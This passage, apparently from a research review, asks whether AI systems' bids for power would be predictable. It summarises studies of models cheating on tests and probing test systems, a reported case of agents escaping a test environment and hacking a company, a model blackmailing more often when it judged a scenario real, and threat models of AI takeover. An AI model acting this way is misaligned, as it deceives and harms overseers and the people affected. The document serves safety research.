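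An observer who knows only that one of these two models is running, with equal chances of each, has about 0.90 bits of uncertainty about whether it will cheat in a given run. Learning which model it is lowers the average uncertainty to about 0.51 bits. Knowing the developer is less useful, because models from the same developer can cheat at very different rates. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, both far below the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

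AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less, and AISI thinks training methods explain much of the difference. The kinds of cheating varied widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 21 of 22 models cheated on a set of hacking problems. Strict instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but increased it in four models. The remaining cheating shifted from looking up answers online to probing the test system.

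This is some evidence for a weak form of convergence. Nearly all the models look for shortcuts, and some try another route when one is closed. Even a modest goal can sometimes lead an agent to seek access far beyond its task. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. But one model cheated almost eighty times as often as another, which we wouldn't expect if nearly any goal made cheating attractive regardless of training.

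### Whether errors become more random

An AI system that fails by pursuing the wrong goal should fail in a consistent way, while one that fails at random may be harder to predict but less able to carry out a long plan. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. They had models attempt the same tasks many times and split the errors into two parts:

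error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence is measured as the share of error due to variance.

Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about equally coherent or less coherent on the hardest ones. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

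Graham and colleagues argue that this measure can be misleading. A model that answers correctly in eight of nine attempts gets the maximum incoherence score of 1, because its only error is random, but a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scores 0.125. So a model's incoherence score can rise while the model becomes more accurate and more consistent. When Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the hardest questions in the same data, the largest model in each of three families was more consistent than the smallest.

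Graham and colleagues asked 16 leading models 175 clear questions, 20 times each. Some were about what a model would do if it could escape its developers' control. On average, the models' answers varied by only about 0.09 bits per question. But what a model writes about itself may not match what it does. Graham and colleagues cite other research that found models' stated preferences didn't predict their behavior on real tasks.

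The criticism applies less to the finding about longer reasoning, because Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less coherent but about as accurate.

A bid for power would probably take many steps. If an agent has a 1% chance of straying from its plan at each step and never corrects itself, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps as planned. An agent that corrects its mistakes could do much better. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduces incoherence, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

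### Predicting the first real opportunity

No AI system has held unchecked power, so any forecast of what one would do with it has to start from behavior under constraint. In *Giving AIs Safe Motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes safe situations, in which an AI system couldn't do catastrophic harm even if it tried, from dangerous ones, in which an attempt to take control might succeed. Developers can train and test systems in safe situations, but they need those systems to behave well in dangerous ones, where the first failure could be irreversible.

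Carlsmith suggests that developers first get systems to behave well in safe situations and check that they aren't just pretending, then study how well the good behavior carries over when circumstances change. It might not carry over even in a system that isn't pretending. The system may never have had a chance to gain much power, and might respond to such a chance in a way its developers wouldn't expect from its past behavior.

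Pretending is a particular concern because some models recognize tests. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation seemed to be a test. In another study, models could often tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations, though Summerfield and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove a model knows when someone is testing it.

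Suppose a model recognizes 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in them. In the other 5%, and in real use, it misbehaves 20% of the time. Testers would see misbehavior in only 1% of tests, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't bring that figure closer to 20%.

Small misdeeds may still be a useful warning. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the view that a model that cheats when little is at stake is a concern for higher-stakes settings. There is some support for this view. InternetUA describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem if they had earlier seen a successful cheat, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

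Good behavior at low stakes is less reassuring. In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at the lowest levels of conflict, but exceeded them 70% of the time at the middle levels. GPT-5.2's restraint also misled its opponents. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of backing down just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack. An observer who had watched only the calm part of a game would have been misled in the same way.

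### How AI systems differ from rulers

The record of human rulers can't fill this gap by itself, because AI systems differ from rulers in ways that affect how predictable they are.

| | Rulers | AI systems | Likely effect on predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of goals | Upbringing, experience and ideology | Training and instructions | Higher if testing reveals the goals, lower if it doesn't |
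| Mortality | They die, and most fear death | Developers can store and restore them | Lower, because a shared motive may be missing |
| Copying | Each is one person | Many copies can run at once | Higher for a well-tested model, but copies can fail together |
| Need for allies | They need soldiers and officials | They need people for now, and perhaps not later | Higher while the need lasts, then lower |
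| Knowledge of history | Each knows a little of it | They train on a vast written record | Higher, if they imitate common human patterns |

Developers can test the same model in thousands of situations before giving it power, which nobody could do with Stalin before he became general secretary. They can also look for the causes of its behavior in its training. However, Graham and colleagues found that models trained to misbehave in one narrow way often contradicted themselves, even about who they were, so these models may be poor stand-ins for a capable system that pursues a bad goal consistently.

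Fear of death gives rulers with very different aims a common reason to hold on to office. An AI system may have no such fear, so whether it resists removal would depend more on its other goals. It also doesn't age, so if it has long-term goals, it could gain more than a human from power that takes decades to acquire, or it could wait longer than any human before trying to seize power.

Copies of one model may behave much more alike than people do, so testing a hundred copies provides less evidence than studying a hundred rulers. If the copies' choices have a correlation of 0.9, they provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent cases. Different agents can also imitate each other. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Researchers have found much weaker imitation among governments. An observer who sees the first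 few agents cheat could predict that others will follow, but small differences at the start could lead to very different results.

AI systems still need people to supply electricity, replace chips and keep them running. A system with survival as a goal would have to keep those people cooperative, much as a ruler whose power is contested has to satisfy his generals. If machines took over this work, the system would no longer face that pressure, and its behavior could depend more on its particular goals. Copies of the system might not obstruct it the way a ruler's allies obstruct him, but systems from other developers could.

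Language models learn from accounts of coups, wars and dictatorships, so they may copy the habits of human rulers even when those habits don't serve the models' own goals. The models' refusal to concede anything in Payne's games may partly reflect what people have written about strategy, though Payne leaves the cause open. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran the games only in English and asks whether associations learned from other languages could make models more restrained. If AI systems sought power in the same ways as past rulers, we would have to rule out imitation before treating this as evidence that actors with almost any goal tend to seek power.
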